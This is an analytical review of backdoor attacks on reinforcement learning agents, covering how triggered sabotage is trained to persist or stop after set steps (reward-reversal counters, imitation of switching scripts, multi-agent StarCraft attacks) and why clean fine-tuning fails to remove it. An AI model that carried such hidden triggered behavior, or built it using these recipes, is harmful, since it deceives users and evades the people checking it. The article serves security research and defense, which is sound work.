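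An OFF-trigger, a second trigger that returns the agent to normal behavior, would help an attacker avoid detection because anyone who examined the agent afterward would find it behaving normally. But Yang and colleagues do not report training an agent with an OFF-trigger or testing one. Their agent returned to the user's goal when they edited its internal values by hand, which suggests that switching back is possible, but not that an observation can cause it. The attack Yu, Liu and colleagues published in 2022 needs no OFF-trigger because training restores the normal reward after a fixed number of steps.

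### Naturally occurring triggers

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) also treats the backdoor as a second task for the agent to learn. It focuses mainly on triggers that can occur naturally in the environment, such as a particular arrangement of objects. An attacker can produce such a trigger without tampering with the agent's camera or software.

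In the main example, the agent has to reach a green square without stepping into lava. A line of lava with one gap crosses the grid, and three more lava squares lie elsewhere. The trigger is a cross or "T" formed by these three squares and the line. If the agent sees that shape, it can earn a reward only by stepping into one of the lava squares in it. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and stepped into the lava pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

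Ashcraft and Karra use a reward rule similar to that of Yang and colleagues, in which what the agent has seen determines which outcome is rewarded, but they leave the recurrent part out of the network. The agent doesn't need memory because the trigger is also its destination, so it can keep the pattern in view as it walks there. If the pattern vanished after one step, the agent would have no signal to continue.

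They also added a trigger to Atari Boxing, either by graying out a corner of the image or by multiplying the game's memory values by ten and keeping the remainder after division by 255. They reversed the sign of the reward while the trigger was active. The agents averaged 52 points in clean games and −60 or −66 in triggered ones. These networks had no recurrent layers either.

*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to four environments. Only one, Colorful Memory, used a recurrent network. The table compares the three studies by whether the agent had memory and whether it could still see the trigger when it had to act.

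| Year | Environment | Recurrent? | Trigger still in view? | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Grid world with holes | Yes, LSTM | No, it lasts one step | 54.9% to 100% |
| 2021 | Parameterized LavaWorld | No | Yes, the agent walks into it | 94% |
| 2025 | LavaWorld | No | Yes, it alters the observations | 98% |
| 2025 | Randomized LavaWorld | No | Yes, the agent walks into it | 93% |
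| 2025 | Modified Safety Gymnasium | No | Yes, two blocks stay beside the agent | 98% |
| 2025 | Colorful Memory | Yes, GRU | Depends on the trigger | 100% |

The 2025 percentages are averages over trained models. For LavaWorld, Randomized LavaWorld and Colorful Memory, Ashcraft and colleagues included only models that had learned both behaviors well, so those averages don't measure how often training succeeds. In Safety Gymnasium, 239 of 240 backdoored models reached 95% success on the triggered task, but only 99 of 741 did in Randomized LavaWorld. A backdoor can therefore be hard to train even when it requires no memory.

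### A memory task with a backdoor

Colorful Memory is the closest of these environments to the grid world of Yang and colleagues. The agent starts in a room with a green ball or a green key, then goes down a corridor that ends with one of each. It has to choose the object it saw at the start, while a backdoored agent should choose the other one. The agent's network uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTM units but have no separate cell state.

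The triggers are patterns of wall colors. The End Trigger covers nine squares at the far end of the corridor, so the agent sees it near the time it chooses an object. The Room Trigger covers three squares of the starting room's wall. The agent sees it at the beginning, and the room is behind it by the time it chooses. Some models were trained with one of these triggers and some with both.

Only the Room Trigger, used alone, tests whether the effect lasts after the trigger is gone. Ashcraft and colleagues don't report its results separately, but they included only backdoored models with a 100% success rate, four for each combination of trigger type and network size. Since there were two network sizes, eight models must have responded reliably to the Room Trigger alone. The number of other models that failed to learn it is unknown.

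Those eight models are good evidence that a trigger can have an effect after it leaves the observation, but the network may not have had to remember the trigger. The object and the Room Trigger are both visible at the start, so when the trigger is present and the object is a ball, the network could immediately store "key" and then carry out the normal task with the wrong object in memory. The task already trains the agent to remember an object, so the backdoor needs little extra memory. In the grid world, by contrast, the user's destination is always the same, so the attacker has to train the network to remember something that the normal task doesn't require.

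At first, the backdoored agents in Colorful Memory often chose the wrong object when there was no trigger, especially when the wall colors resembled the trigger pattern. To reduce these errors, Ashcraft and colleagues added "close-to-trigger" environments, in which they changed a few squares of the pattern and rewarded the normal choice. Of the ten environments running in parallel, two contained the trigger, four were ordinary and four were close to the trigger. They say this reduced the unwanted behavior but don't give figures.

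Close-to-trigger training teaches the agent to recognize the trigger more precisely, but it might not have prevented the false activation in the empty 23×23 grid, where nothing resembled the trigger.

With six possible colors per square, the three-square Room Trigger is one of 216 possible patterns, so it would appear by chance about once in 216 ordinary episodes. A user who ran 1,000 tests would probably encounter it several times. The nine-square End Trigger is one of more than ten million patterns and would almost never appear by accident, but the attacker would have to produce it near the moment of choice.

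### Whether persistence needs its own training

None of these studies compares an agent trained to continue after the trigger with an otherwise identical agent trained only while the trigger was visible. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with a different kind of agent, which chooses actions using a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The attack changes only the world model, and the target behavior is a fixed action. The trigger is a magenta sphere visible for about 16% of a simulated episode.

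Their training leaves the environment's reward unchanged and adds two penalties for departing from the target action, one while the sphere is visible and one shortly afterward. They tested the effect of each penalty on DreamerV3, an agent with a recurrent world model. They measured the distance between the agent's action and the target action, where 0 is an exact match, during the trigger and for the same number of steps afterward.

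In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, the error with both penalties was 0.017 during the trigger and 0.008 afterward. Without the second penalty, the error was 0.018 during the trigger but rose to 0.80 afterward, close to the clean agent's 0.93. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, removing the second penalty raised the error after the trigger from 0.27 to 0.61, compared with 0.89 for the clean agent. So some of the effect can persist without training for it, but most of the control after the trigger came from training on those steps.

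In the finger task, Huang and colleagues applied the second penalty for at most eight steps after the sphere disappeared, yet the error stayed near zero over the following 80 steps. This fits the idea that a recurrent network can learn a self-sustaining state from a short stretch of training, although the finger's changed position may also have helped. In the drawer task, though, the agent's actions gradually moved away from the target.

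Huang and colleagues also attacked TD-MPC2, an agent that plans from a short window of recent observations. In the finger task, its error rose from 0.14 while the sphere was visible to 0.90 after it disappeared. The attack reduced the agent's score by 99.8% when the sphere stayed in view for the whole episode, and by 17.9% when it appeared briefly. They attribute the weak persistence to TD-MPC2's limited memory. But they trained TD-MPC2 with the second penalty on only two steps after the trigger, compared with eight for the recurrent agents, which may also have contributed.

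## Training the behavior to last a set number of steps

Yang and colleagues trained their grid-world agent to pursue the attacker's goal until the episode ended. In 2022, Yu and colleagues objected that such a lasting effect destroys the attack's stealth. They studied a program that assigns customers' jobs to machines in a cloud data center. If one trigger made the program perform badly from then on, response times would stay high and the operator would probably investigate. A slowdown lasting only seven jobs could pass for ordinary congestion. Yu and colleagues therefore designed their backdoor to stop after a number of steps that the attacker sets during training.

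In *Don't Watch Me*, Yu and Liu (2022) give a second reason to limit the duration. Their agent drives a car and learns from a replay memory, a store of past steps that training reuses. If malicious rewards continued to the end of each triggered episode, they would take up too much of this memory, and the agent would drive worse when no trigger was present.

### A trigger spread over several observations

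The trigger in the cloud attack is a relation among several successive observations, so no single observation reveals it. One of the triggers compares four successive values, d0 to d3, and requires all of the following:

- d1 − d0 is between −3 and −2.6;
- d2 − d1 is between 90 and 100;
- d3 − d2 is between −25 and −12;
- d3 − d0 is between 70 and 79.

Yu and colleagues don't say what these values measure, but they fit job sizes, which in their experiment average 200 million instructions with a standard deviation of 20 million. If so, jobs of 155, 152.2, 247 and 230 million instructions would complete the trigger. None of those sizes is extreme, but if job sizes are independent, the pattern would appear by chance only about once in tens of millions of four-job sequences.

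Accidental triggers should therefore be very rare, but a trained network only approximates these limits and might also respond to sequences that nearly match. Yu and colleagues don't report testing near matches, but the driving study offers a little evidence. In one highway run that Yu and Liu plotted, other cars made maneuvers like the attacker's but from the wrong positions, and the victim crashed only after the real trigger.

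### A counter that reverses the reward

The agent in the cloud attack is a deep recurrent Q-network, the LSTM-based design that Hausknecht and Stone introduced. It estimates the long-term value of each possible action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate toward

y = r + γ · max Q(next step),

where r is the reward just received, Q is the network's own estimate for the next step, and γ, here 0.9, discounts future rewards.

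To train the backdoor, the training program inserts triggers at random points in the stream of jobs and keeps a counter that starts each episode at zero. When the last observation of a trigger arrives, the program sets the counter to L, the number of steps the backdoor behavior should last. While the counter is above zero, the program replaces the reward r with 1 − r and lowers the counter by one at each step.

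The original reward lies between 0 and 1, so the reversed reward does too. A good assignment that would normally earn 0.9 now earns 0.1, and a bad one earns 0.9 instead of 0.1. The program doesn't need to specify which bad action to take, because the agent finds harmful assignments by the same trial and error it uses to find good ones.

The reward reversal starts at the step that completes the trigger. With L = 7, it covers that step and the next six, so the agent has to remember a completed trigger for six steps.

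The counter exists only in the training program, so the finished policy must use its own memory to track how long ago the trigger ended. The grid-world agent of Yang and colleagues only had to remember whether a trigger had appeared, but the cloud agent also needs something like a timer. It learns to stop because normal rewards follow the reversed ones, and an agent that kept making bad assignments would then lose reward.

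A gradually decaying value in an LSTM cell could act as this timer. Suppose a trigger sets one cell to 1, the forget gate stays at 0.86, and the agent misbehaves while the cell is above 0.37. The cell holds 0.40 after six steps and 0.35 after seven, so the agent stops misbehaving on time. Longer durations are harder to time this way. For L = 42, even with the best constant forget gate, the cell's value drops by only about 0.009 between the last step of the attack and the first normal step, so a small disturbance could change when the attack stops. Yu and colleagues didn't examine the cell values, so it is unknown whether their networks work this way.

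### Why training needs consecutive steps

Standard Q-learning draws individual steps from the replay memory at random. Yu and Liu point out that this would break up the sequences the backdoor depends on.

Suppose training draws a step from the middle of an attack, where a good assignment earned 0.1. Without the preceding jobs, the LSTM cannot distinguish this step from an ordinary one with the same job size and queues, so it can only learn the average reward across both kinds of step. If 5% of such steps fall within an attack and the rest earn 0.9, the average is 0.86. The estimated reward for the good assignment stays high, so the backdoor hardly forms.

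The cloud and driving attacks therefore train on runs of consecutive steps. The driving study used batches of four runs, each shorter than 30 steps. A run should include the trigger, the reversed rewards and some of the normal rewards that follow, so that the agent learns to start and stop the behavior. Neither study reports a comparison with random sampling, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

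### The cloud-scheduling experiment

The simulated data center had ten virtual machines, five suited to computing and five to input and output. Each episode had 1,000 jobs, which arrived at average rates of 10 to 30 per second. For each job, the agent received the job's type, its size and the waiting times at nine of the ten machines, then chose a machine. The reward was the job's ideal running time divided by the time from its arrival to its completion. An average job takes 0.1 seconds to run on a suitable machine, so if it also waits 0.1 seconds, the reward is 0.5. The network had two LSTM layers of 64 units each.

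Yu and colleagues measured three things. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggers after which the agent's performance fell. Clean performance is the backdoored agent's performance without triggers as a percentage of a normally trained agent's. For the duration they introduced the attack persistence rate (APR):

APR = 1 − |designed duration − observed duration| / designed duration.

They tested four triggers at five job rates. The table gives the range of results across those rates.

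| Trigger length | Intended duration | ASR | APR | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 7 steps | 98–100% | 0.98–1.00 | 96–97% |
| 4 steps | 4 steps | 97–99% | 0.96–0.98 | 98% |
| 5 steps | 6 steps | 91–99% | 0.93–0.99 | 96–97% |
| 6 steps | 3 steps | 97–99% | 0.96–0.99 | 98–99% |

The table's averages are 97.8% for ASR and 97.5% for clean performance. The paper's abstract gives these two figures the other way round.

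Clean performance was one to three percentage points lower for the two longer attacks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the duration, which is plausible because longer attacks put more reversed rewards into training. But the gap is small, and the triggers also differed in length and complexity.

The five-step trigger was the hardest to learn. Most training runs converged in about 500 iterations, but runs with this trigger took longer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its conditional rule. If the third value is more than 6 below the second, the fifth must be 43 to 50 above the fourth. Otherwise, the fifth must be 85 to 90 below the fourth. The network therefore has to retain how the third value compared with the second until the fifth arrives. Doubling the number of LSTM units sped up convergence, and using four layers instead of two sped it up more.

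In a separate test, Yu and colleagues raised the duration of the first attack from 7 steps to 42, past their usual limit of ten, and found that the longer attack did more damage. They report this only in plots of reward and response time and give no APR. The test suggests that the effect can last well beyond ten steps, but it doesn't establish that the agent can stop close to step 42.

### What the persistence score can hide

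An attack designed to last 7 steps has an APR of 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71, whether it lasts 5 steps or 9. But an attack that stops early does less damage, while one that runs over is easier to notice. An average APR doesn't show which error the agent tends to make.

The same error also lowers the score more when the intended duration is shorter. Being one step off lowers it by 0.14 for an intended 7 steps and by 0.33 for an intended 3. An attack that lasts more than twice as long as intended gets a negative score.

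Even so, the published scores are high enough to suggest that the agents learned to stop the behavior as well as start it. For the seven-step attack, an average of 0.98 would result if about one attack in seven were off by a single step and the rest were exact.

It is less certain how accurately the agents stopped, because Yu and colleagues don't explain how they measured duration. With the five-step trigger at 10 jobs per second, the ASR was 91% and the APR was 0.93. If each failed attack had counted as lasting zero steps, the APR could not have exceeded 0.91. Yu and colleagues therefore either left failures out of the average or used different criteria for success and duration. A backlog of jobs could also account for part of the measured duration, since response times can stay high after the agent has returned to normal.

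### A car that never has to stop misbehaving

Yu and Liu use the same kind of counter, but the agent receives their malicious reward for crashing and for getting close to the vehicle ahead. The attacker triggers the backdoor by driving in a particular way. In one version, the attacker's car starts 30 to 60 meters ahead in the lane to the right of the victim. It pulls into the victim's lane while accelerating to 25 meters per second, cruises for one step, then returns to the right lane and slows to 20.

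They count an attack as successful if the car crashes within the intended duration. Their main network combines a GRU layer with attention, which gives more weight to the vehicles most relevant to the decision. The car it controlled crashed in 98.5% to 100% of triggered trials with two highway triggers, one for overtaking on a two-way road and one for a roundabout.

A recurrent network without attention reached only 33% to 79%, and a network with attention but no recurrence reached 0% to 31%. The attention mechanism compares vehicles only at the current moment, so the network without recurrence has no memory of the earlier maneuvers. The 31% comes from the roundabout, where the same network crashed in 36% of runs even without a trigger, so the trigger may have contributed little to that result.

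These results suggest that recognizing the maneuver requires memory, but they don't show whether the agent can end the backdoor behavior after a set number of steps. The crash ends the episode, so the car never has to return to normal driving after a successful attack.

### Longer durations in teams of agents

In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) put a backdoor in only one agent of a team. The team is eight trained marines fighting computer-controlled units in StarCraft. The marines share a goal, but each chooses its own actions from what it can observe, using a network with a GRU layer. The trigger is an enemy unit that steps back and forth at set distances from the backdoored marine over five time steps. The backdoor behavior is intended to last 20 steps.

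During those 20 steps, the training program gives the backdoored marine a reward with two equally weighted parts. The first reverses the team's reward R as

R_max + R_min − R,

which becomes 1 − r when rewards range from 0 to 1. The second counts how many teammates change their next action because of what the backdoored marine does. To calculate it, the program saves the game, lets the marine take its normal action and records how the teammates respond. It then restores the game and every agent's hidden state, and repeats the step with the malicious action.

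ASR here measures the relative drop in the team's win rate, unlike in the cloud experiment. The reported ASR was 91.6% for teams trained with VDN and 90.7% for teams trained with QMIX, two standard algorithms for cooperative agents. The clean VDN team won 95.6% of its games, so an ASR of 91.6% means the backdoored team still won about 8% of triggered games. With the reversed reward alone, ASR fell to 79.1% for VDN and 69.0% for QMIX.

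A win rate can't show whether the marine stopped misbehaving after 20 steps. In the game the study describes in detail, the attack period ran from step 11 to step 30, and the marine drew teammates away from the fight until the whole team died. The clean game used for comparison ended at step 31. A 20-step attack can therefore last almost until the game ends, leaving little chance to see whether the marine returns to normal.

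*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to more StarCraft maps, a third training algorithm (MAPPO), and Pursuit, a game in which eight agents try to surround ten evaders. The agents again have GRU layers. The behavior was meant to last 20 steps on two StarCraft maps and 40 steps on a third map and in Pursuit.

They replaced the reversed reward with one for bringing teammates closer to a failure state. To find this state, they searched recorded games for the step with the lowest team reward and took the observations that followed it. On the eight-marine map, the new attack's ASR for VDN was 96.7%, compared with 91.6% for the 2024 attack. Across all three maps and algorithms, the new attack's ASR ranged from 81.1% to 100%, and MAPPO teams were the hardest to defeat.

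The 40-step duration is four times the limit in the cloud study, but Fang and colleagues measured only win rates and rewards. In Pursuit, most agents' rewards didn't recover quickly when the attack period ended. Fang and colleagues explain that the backdoored agent had led its teammates into bad positions, and they needed time to return. That is plausible, but rewards would also stay low if the backdoored agent had kept misbehaving past step 40. Comparing its actions after that step with a clean agent's in the same situations would help separate the two explanations.

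A comparison table in *BLAST* lists the duration of the cloud, driving and *BLAST* attacks as "controllable." Only the cloud study reports how long the effect lasted, so for the other two attacks "controllable" refers to how long the training program changed the reward. In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested their BehaviorGuard defense against a similar attack, in which a patch appears in each corner of the screen in turn and the misbehavior begins afterward. They report how much of the agent's performance the defense restored, but not how long the misbehavior lasted without it.

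## Training persistence by imitating a policy that switches

An attacker can also write the switch as an ordinary program and then train a recurrent network to copy it. Wang and colleagues did this in *BACKDOORL*, where the victim plays a two-player game and the trigger is a movement by its opponent. They built the backdoor in three steps:

1. They trained a policy to lose the game as quickly as possible.
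2. They wrote a script that plays to win until the trigger appears and then switches to the losing policy, and they recorded its games.
3. They trained an LSTM to reproduce the script's actions from the recorded observations.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) introduced the games in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. The players are simulated four-legged "ants" or humanoids. In Run to Goal, two players start face to face, and each races to a finish line behind the other. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, each player tries to knock the other over or push it out of a ring. Players observe their own bodies and their opponent's position and joint angles, so a movement such as bending an arm can serve as the trigger.

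### A policy that loses quickly

Because Wang and colleagues expected the LSTM's record of the trigger to fade, they wanted the victim to lose before that happened.

To train the losing policy, they adapted a method from *Adversarial Policies*, in which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat a victim that had stopped learning. A player that no longer learns is simply part of the environment, so the two-player game becomes an ordinary one-player task. Wang and colleagues instead held the opponent fixed and trained the victim to do badly against it. The losing policy maximizes

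Σ γ^t · (c − R(t)),

where R(t) is the victim's usual reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and c is a negative constant. Subtracting R turns a defeat, which costs 1,000 points under the rules of Bansal and colleagues, into a gain of 1,000. The constant c charges the agent for every step the game lasts. With c = −1 and no discounting, for example, a defeat after 54 steps earns 946 points and a defeat after 110 steps earns 890.

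A player could also lose by doing nothing, but that can be slow. In Run to Goal, a motionless ant blocks the opponent's path, so the opponent has to go around it. The ant would lose faster if it stepped aside. Wang and colleagues wanted to find such behavior through training instead of designing it for each game. The table compares their losing policy with a player that does nothing.

| Game | Steps to lose, trained policy | Steps to lose, doing nothing | Time saved | Steps left after a 25-step trigger |
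|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 223.48 | 265.79 | 15.9% | 198 |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 53.56 | 109.87 | 51.3% | 29 |
| You Shall Not Pass (Humans) | 62.96 | 71.68 | 12.2% | 38 |
| Sumo (Humans) | 40.23 | 60.87 | 33.9% | 15 |

The last column roughly estimates how long the victim has to remember the trigger, assuming the victim starts losing at the trigger's first step, as the script does. The 25 steps are the attack's default trigger length, according to Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), who rebuilt the attack for their defense study, *PolicyCleanse*.

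In Run to Goal (Humans), an LSTM cell with a forget gate of 0.99 would keep 75% of its record over the remaining 29 steps. If the victim did nothing, the record would have to last about 85 steps, and the cell would keep 43% of it. For ants, 198 steps remain even with the trained policy, and the cell would keep only 14%.

Wang and colleagues also report that most of 500 sampled games with the fully trained victim lasted 60 to 70 steps. That sample can hardly have included many ant games, since even the policy trained to lose needed 223 steps on average.

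Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that losing quickly matters. When they built versions of the attack in which the triggered victim did nothing or moved at random, it failed in at most 39.4% of ant games and 75.9% of humanoid games, less often than victims with the fast-losing policy. They also trained a version that took 14% to 59% longer to lose, and its trigger had little effect in three of the four games. They suggest that the LSTM's limited memory may be one reason, but the slower policy was also less effective at losing, so memory may not be the main cause.

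### A script for the network to copy

The script chooses its policy by a simple rule:

π_script = π_fail if the trigger has appeared, and π_win otherwise.

A flag in the script records whether the trigger has appeared. To produce training data, Wang and colleagues had the script play against an opponent that performed the trigger in some games. They recorded what the victim observed and did, but left out the flag.

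They then trained the LSTM by behavioral cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. Training minimizes

Σ_i Σ_t ℓ( π(s_i(t)), a_i(t) ),

where s_i(t) is the observation at step t of game i, a_i(t) is the script's action there, and ℓ measures the distance between the network's action and the script's, for example by squaring the difference.

Cloning trains a network to use memory when the script acts differently on similar observations. Suppose the script sets one joint to +1 in a normal game and to −1 in a triggered game, and the current observation is the same in both. If 20% of the games have a trigger, a network that doesn't remember it minimizes its mean squared error by choosing the average, 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.64. A network that remembers the trigger can choose the right value in each game and reduce the error to zero. But if the victim is already falling over,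 the current observation may be enough to determine the next action, and the network can copy the script without remembering anything.

The published script is unclear about whether the victim keeps trying to lose after the trigger ends. In the opponent's formula, the flag resets when the trigger ends, and the victim reads that same flag. As written, this would make the victim go back to trying to win, and the LSTM would learn a backdoor that lasts only as long as the trigger. But Wang and colleagues describe triggered games as continuing until the victim fails, so the victim's script presumably kept its own lasting record of the trigger.

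The network must imitate a script that has information it lacks. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. Learners trained only on recordings of an expert often "latched" onto their own past actions and repeated them, because they treated those actions as the expert's. Learners that practiced in the environment during training were better at using the history to work out what the expert knew.

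Latching could make a backdoored victim keep losing even after its memory of the trigger has faded. In the training recordings, a victim that has started to lose keeps losing, so a clone might learn to continue because of its own recent actions. This would help the attacker after a real trigger, but a single mistaken move could also start a defeat without one. It is unknown whether either happened in *BACKDOORL*.

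### Fewer wins, but not always more losses

Wang and colleagues measured win rates from 1,000 games in each environment. Each cell below gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses, in that order. The first two result columns are for the backdoored victim, and the last is for one clean player against another.

| Game | With trigger | Without trigger | Clean players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 23.8 / 2.4 / 73.8 | 49.9 / 5.1 / 45.0 | 51.0 / 3.0 / 46.0 |
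| Run to Goal (Humans) | 9.9 / 69.3 / 20.8 | 47.1 / 0.7 / 52.2 | 47.4 / 1.4 / 51.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass (Humans) | 17.0 / 0.0 / 83.0 | 49.9 / 0.0 / 50.1 | 49.5 / 0.0 / 50.5 |
| Sumo (Humans) | 10.9 / 54.7 / 34.4 | 28.1 / 42.2 / 29.7 | 35.5 / 34.4 / 30.1 |

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. You Shall Not Pass has no ties, so the victim's loss rate in that game rose by as much as its win rate fell.

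Triggered victims do not lose more often in every game, although Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can force its opponent to fail. In Run to Goal (Humans), the trigger reduced the victim's loss rate from 52.2% to 20.8% and raised the tie rate from 0.7% to 69.3%, so an attacker who wanted to win that game would do better not to use it. In Sumo, the victim's loss rate rose by less than five percentage points, and most of the drop in wins was matched by a rise in ties.

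The reward rules may explain the ties. In Run to Goal and Sumo, Bansal and colleagues penalize both players 1,000 points for a tie, the same as for a defeat. A policy trained to minimize its reward therefore gains nothing by losing instead of tying, apart from avoiding any extra steps. In Sumo as Wang and colleagues describe it, a player that falls before its opponent touches it gets a tie, so falling over immediately is a quick way to avoid winning. In Run to Goal, a victim that falls can't win, but the attacker still has to reach its own finish line.

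The experiment would be more convincing if a clean victim had also played against an opponent performing the trigger, because strange movements might confuse any player. Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that learned to exploit a normal victim, winning 86% of its You Shall Not Pass games without ever standing up. Opponents that did nothing or moved at random won less than 1% of the time in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass. A trigger that the attacker picks in advance seems more like these opponents than the trained one, so the backdoor probably accounts for most of the drop in wins.

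Without the trigger, the victim's win rate was within about a percentage point of a clean player's in three of the four games. In Sumo it was 28.1%, against 35.5% for a clean player. The Sumo victims also failed when opponents made other unusual movements, even those of an untrained policy. Guo and colleagues suspect that these victims had learned to respond properly only to normal opponents. When they tried the attack on ants in Sumo, the backdoored ants mostly stood still, which led to long games and many ties.

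### How brief the trigger was

Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker might need to show the trigger for only one step, but the shortest trigger they tested lasted five steps. The table gives the victim's win rate for each trigger length and without a trigger.

| Game | No trigger | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 49.9% | 40.9% | 31.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 5.0% |
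| Run to Goal (Humans) | 47.1% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| You Shall Not Pass (Humans) | 49.9% | 27.8% | 19.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sumo (Humans) | 28.1% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 8.7% |

The paper's text states that longer triggers generally raise the win rate. This matches the figures only if the win rate is the attacker's.

A five-step trigger was enough to prevent many of the humanoid victims' wins. But in Run to Goal (Humans), 84.8% of the games with this trigger were ties, and the attacker won only 4%.

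In two games, the victim never won when the trigger lasted 30 steps or more, but these results are weak evidence about memory. The losing policy takes only about 54 steps to lose one of those games and 63 to lose the other, so a 30-step trigger is present for roughly half that time. A 100-step trigger would normally last longer than the game.

The five-step trigger lowered the win rate by only nine points in the ant game, which requires the longest memory. Guo and colleagues report that a 40-step trigger worked best on ants. The victim's memory of the five-step trigger may fade, or such a short movement by an ant may be hard to recognize. An experimenter could separate these explanations by recording when the victim starts to follow the losing policy and whether it later goes back to trying to win.

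The attack did work with other movements. When the opponent shifted to the left or bent its left arm, the victim won between 0% and 22.9% of matches, depending on the movement and the game.

Wang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that contains the trigger, in Run to Goal (Ants). The victim's win rate fell from 44.2% with 10% poisoning to 40.7% with 20%, 32.6% with 30% and 26.0% with 40%. The cloning error helps explain this pattern. In the earlier example of a joint set to +1 or −1, a network that ignores the trigger has an error of 0.36 if 10% of games contain it and 0.96 if 40% do, so learning to remember the trigger reduces the error less when fewer games contain it. A higher poisoning rate makes the backdoor stronger, but Wang and colleagues warn that it also makes the attack less stealthy.

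### Fine-tuning on clean games

A user who suspects a backdoor could train the victim further on games without the trigger. To test this defense, Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 normal games, trained each victim on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data), and then showed it the trigger again.

| Game | Triggered win rate before | Triggered win rate after | Untriggered win rate before |
|---|---|---|---|
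| Run to Goal (Ants) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 49.9% |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 9.9% | 5.0% | 47.1% |
| You Shall Not Pass (Humans) | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.9% |
| Sumo (Humans) | 10.9% | 22.5% | 28.1% |

After fine-tuning, triggered win rates rose in three games and fell in one, Run to Goal (Humans). Wang and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the drop. Fine-tuning recovered about two thirds of the wins lost to the trigger in Sumo, but only about a fifth in You Shall Not Pass. Another 500 epochs changed the win rates by no more than about one percentage point.

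Training on clean games does little to remove the network's response to the trigger. Suppose one LSTM unit has a hidden value h that stays at zero until the trigger appears, and the network adds w · h to the victim's action. Each training update changes the weight w in proportion to the error in the action multiplied by h. In a clean game h is zero, so w stays the same however large the error is. Correcting w requires games in which the trigger appears and the right response is to keep playing to win.

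*Fine-Pruning* (2018) makes a similar argument about image classifiers, whose backdoor neurons can be inactive on clean images. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) adds that a backdoored classifier already fits clean data well, so ordinary fine-tuning changes its weights only slightly. A survey, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), describes tests in which conventional fine-tuning largely failed to remove backdoors.

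The partial recovery in three games suggests that the victims' backdoors were not completely separate from normal play. According to *Fine-Pruning*, fine-tuning changes the weights of backdoor neurons if clean inputs also activate them. Another explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that the extra training improved the winning policy without erasing the losing one.

Fine-tuning can work better when the training games include the behavior that makes the policy fail. Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned victims against the opponents that had been beating them, and the victims learned to resist those opponents. The user of a backdoored policy can't do the same without first finding the trigger.

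### Imitation compared with changing the reward

The reward-switching method of Yang and colleagues requires less preparation than imitation because the attacker changes only the training environment. An attacker who uses imitation needs a winning policy, a losing policy, a script and a large set of recorded games, and must control how the final network learns. Someone who can tamper only with observations and rewards could not carry out the imitation attack.

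Imitation avoids having to learn both behaviors by trial and error in a single network, which matters most when the task is hard. According to Gleave and colleagues, the players that Bansal and colleagues released had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. An attacker who starts with one of these players doesn't have to teach a new network to walk by trial and error. In *BACKDOORL*, the losing policy took 40 to 60 epochs to train, and the LSTM learned to copy the switching policy in about 150.

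Imitation also trains memory more directly. The network receives the correct action at every step, including the first one after the trigger disappears, whereas the grid-world agent had to learn from a single reward at the end of each episode. Even training on short segments can therefore connect the trigger to some later actions. Bansal and colleagues used segments of only ten steps for their own LSTM players.

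The disadvantage is that the clone trains only on the script's games, and the script never loses its record of the trigger. If the clone's record fades at step 40 and it tries to get back on its feet, it may be in a situation that none of the recordings cover. The grid-world agent trains on its own games, so training penalizes it for forgetting the trigger or switching goals by mistake. The clone gets no training in recovering from its own errors, the weakness Swamy and colleagues identified in learners trained only on recordings.

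Neither study trained the same agent both ways, so we can't tell from their success rates which method produces longer memory. The grid-world agent responded to a trigger that lasted one step, while the shortest trigger in *BACKDOORL* lasted five, but controlling a humanoid is much harder than moving around a grid. An attacker could combine the methods by cloning the script and then training the network further with rewards that switch after the trigger. This could correct the clone's memory lapses, but neither study tried it.

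## Is the behavior remembered, or does the changed situation sustain it?

When a humanoid loses a match 30 steps after its opponent's trigger has ended, its LSTM may still hold a record of the trigger, or the humanoid may have fallen during the trigger and be unable to get up. Both cases count as a working backdoor in win rates and success rates, but only the first is evidence that the network remembers the trigger.

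### Three ways behavior can outlast a trigger

Suppose the delivery robot sees its orange sticker at step 12, turns left, and at step 40 is still driving toward the attacker's destination.

The robot's internal state may record the sticker. Yang et al. and Wang et al. both chose LSTMs with this explanation in mind.

The behavior may also continue because the situation has changed. The left turn put the robot in a different corridor, and from there even a policy without memory might end up in the same place. A fallen robot or a full job queue can also keep the behavior going without memory.

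Alternatively, the robot may be continuing what it was already doing. Some policies receive their own previous action as an input, and having just turned left can be enough to make them keep turning left. Swamy and colleagues saw this kind of latching in learners trained only on recordings. A recurrent network can do it without receiving its previous action, because it can infer its recent movements from what it has observed. Such a network remembers its own behavior but may no longer hold any information about the sticker.

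These explanations can also combine. Memory might keep a humanoid on the losing policy for ten steps, after which gravity does the rest.

### Why a success rate can't separate them

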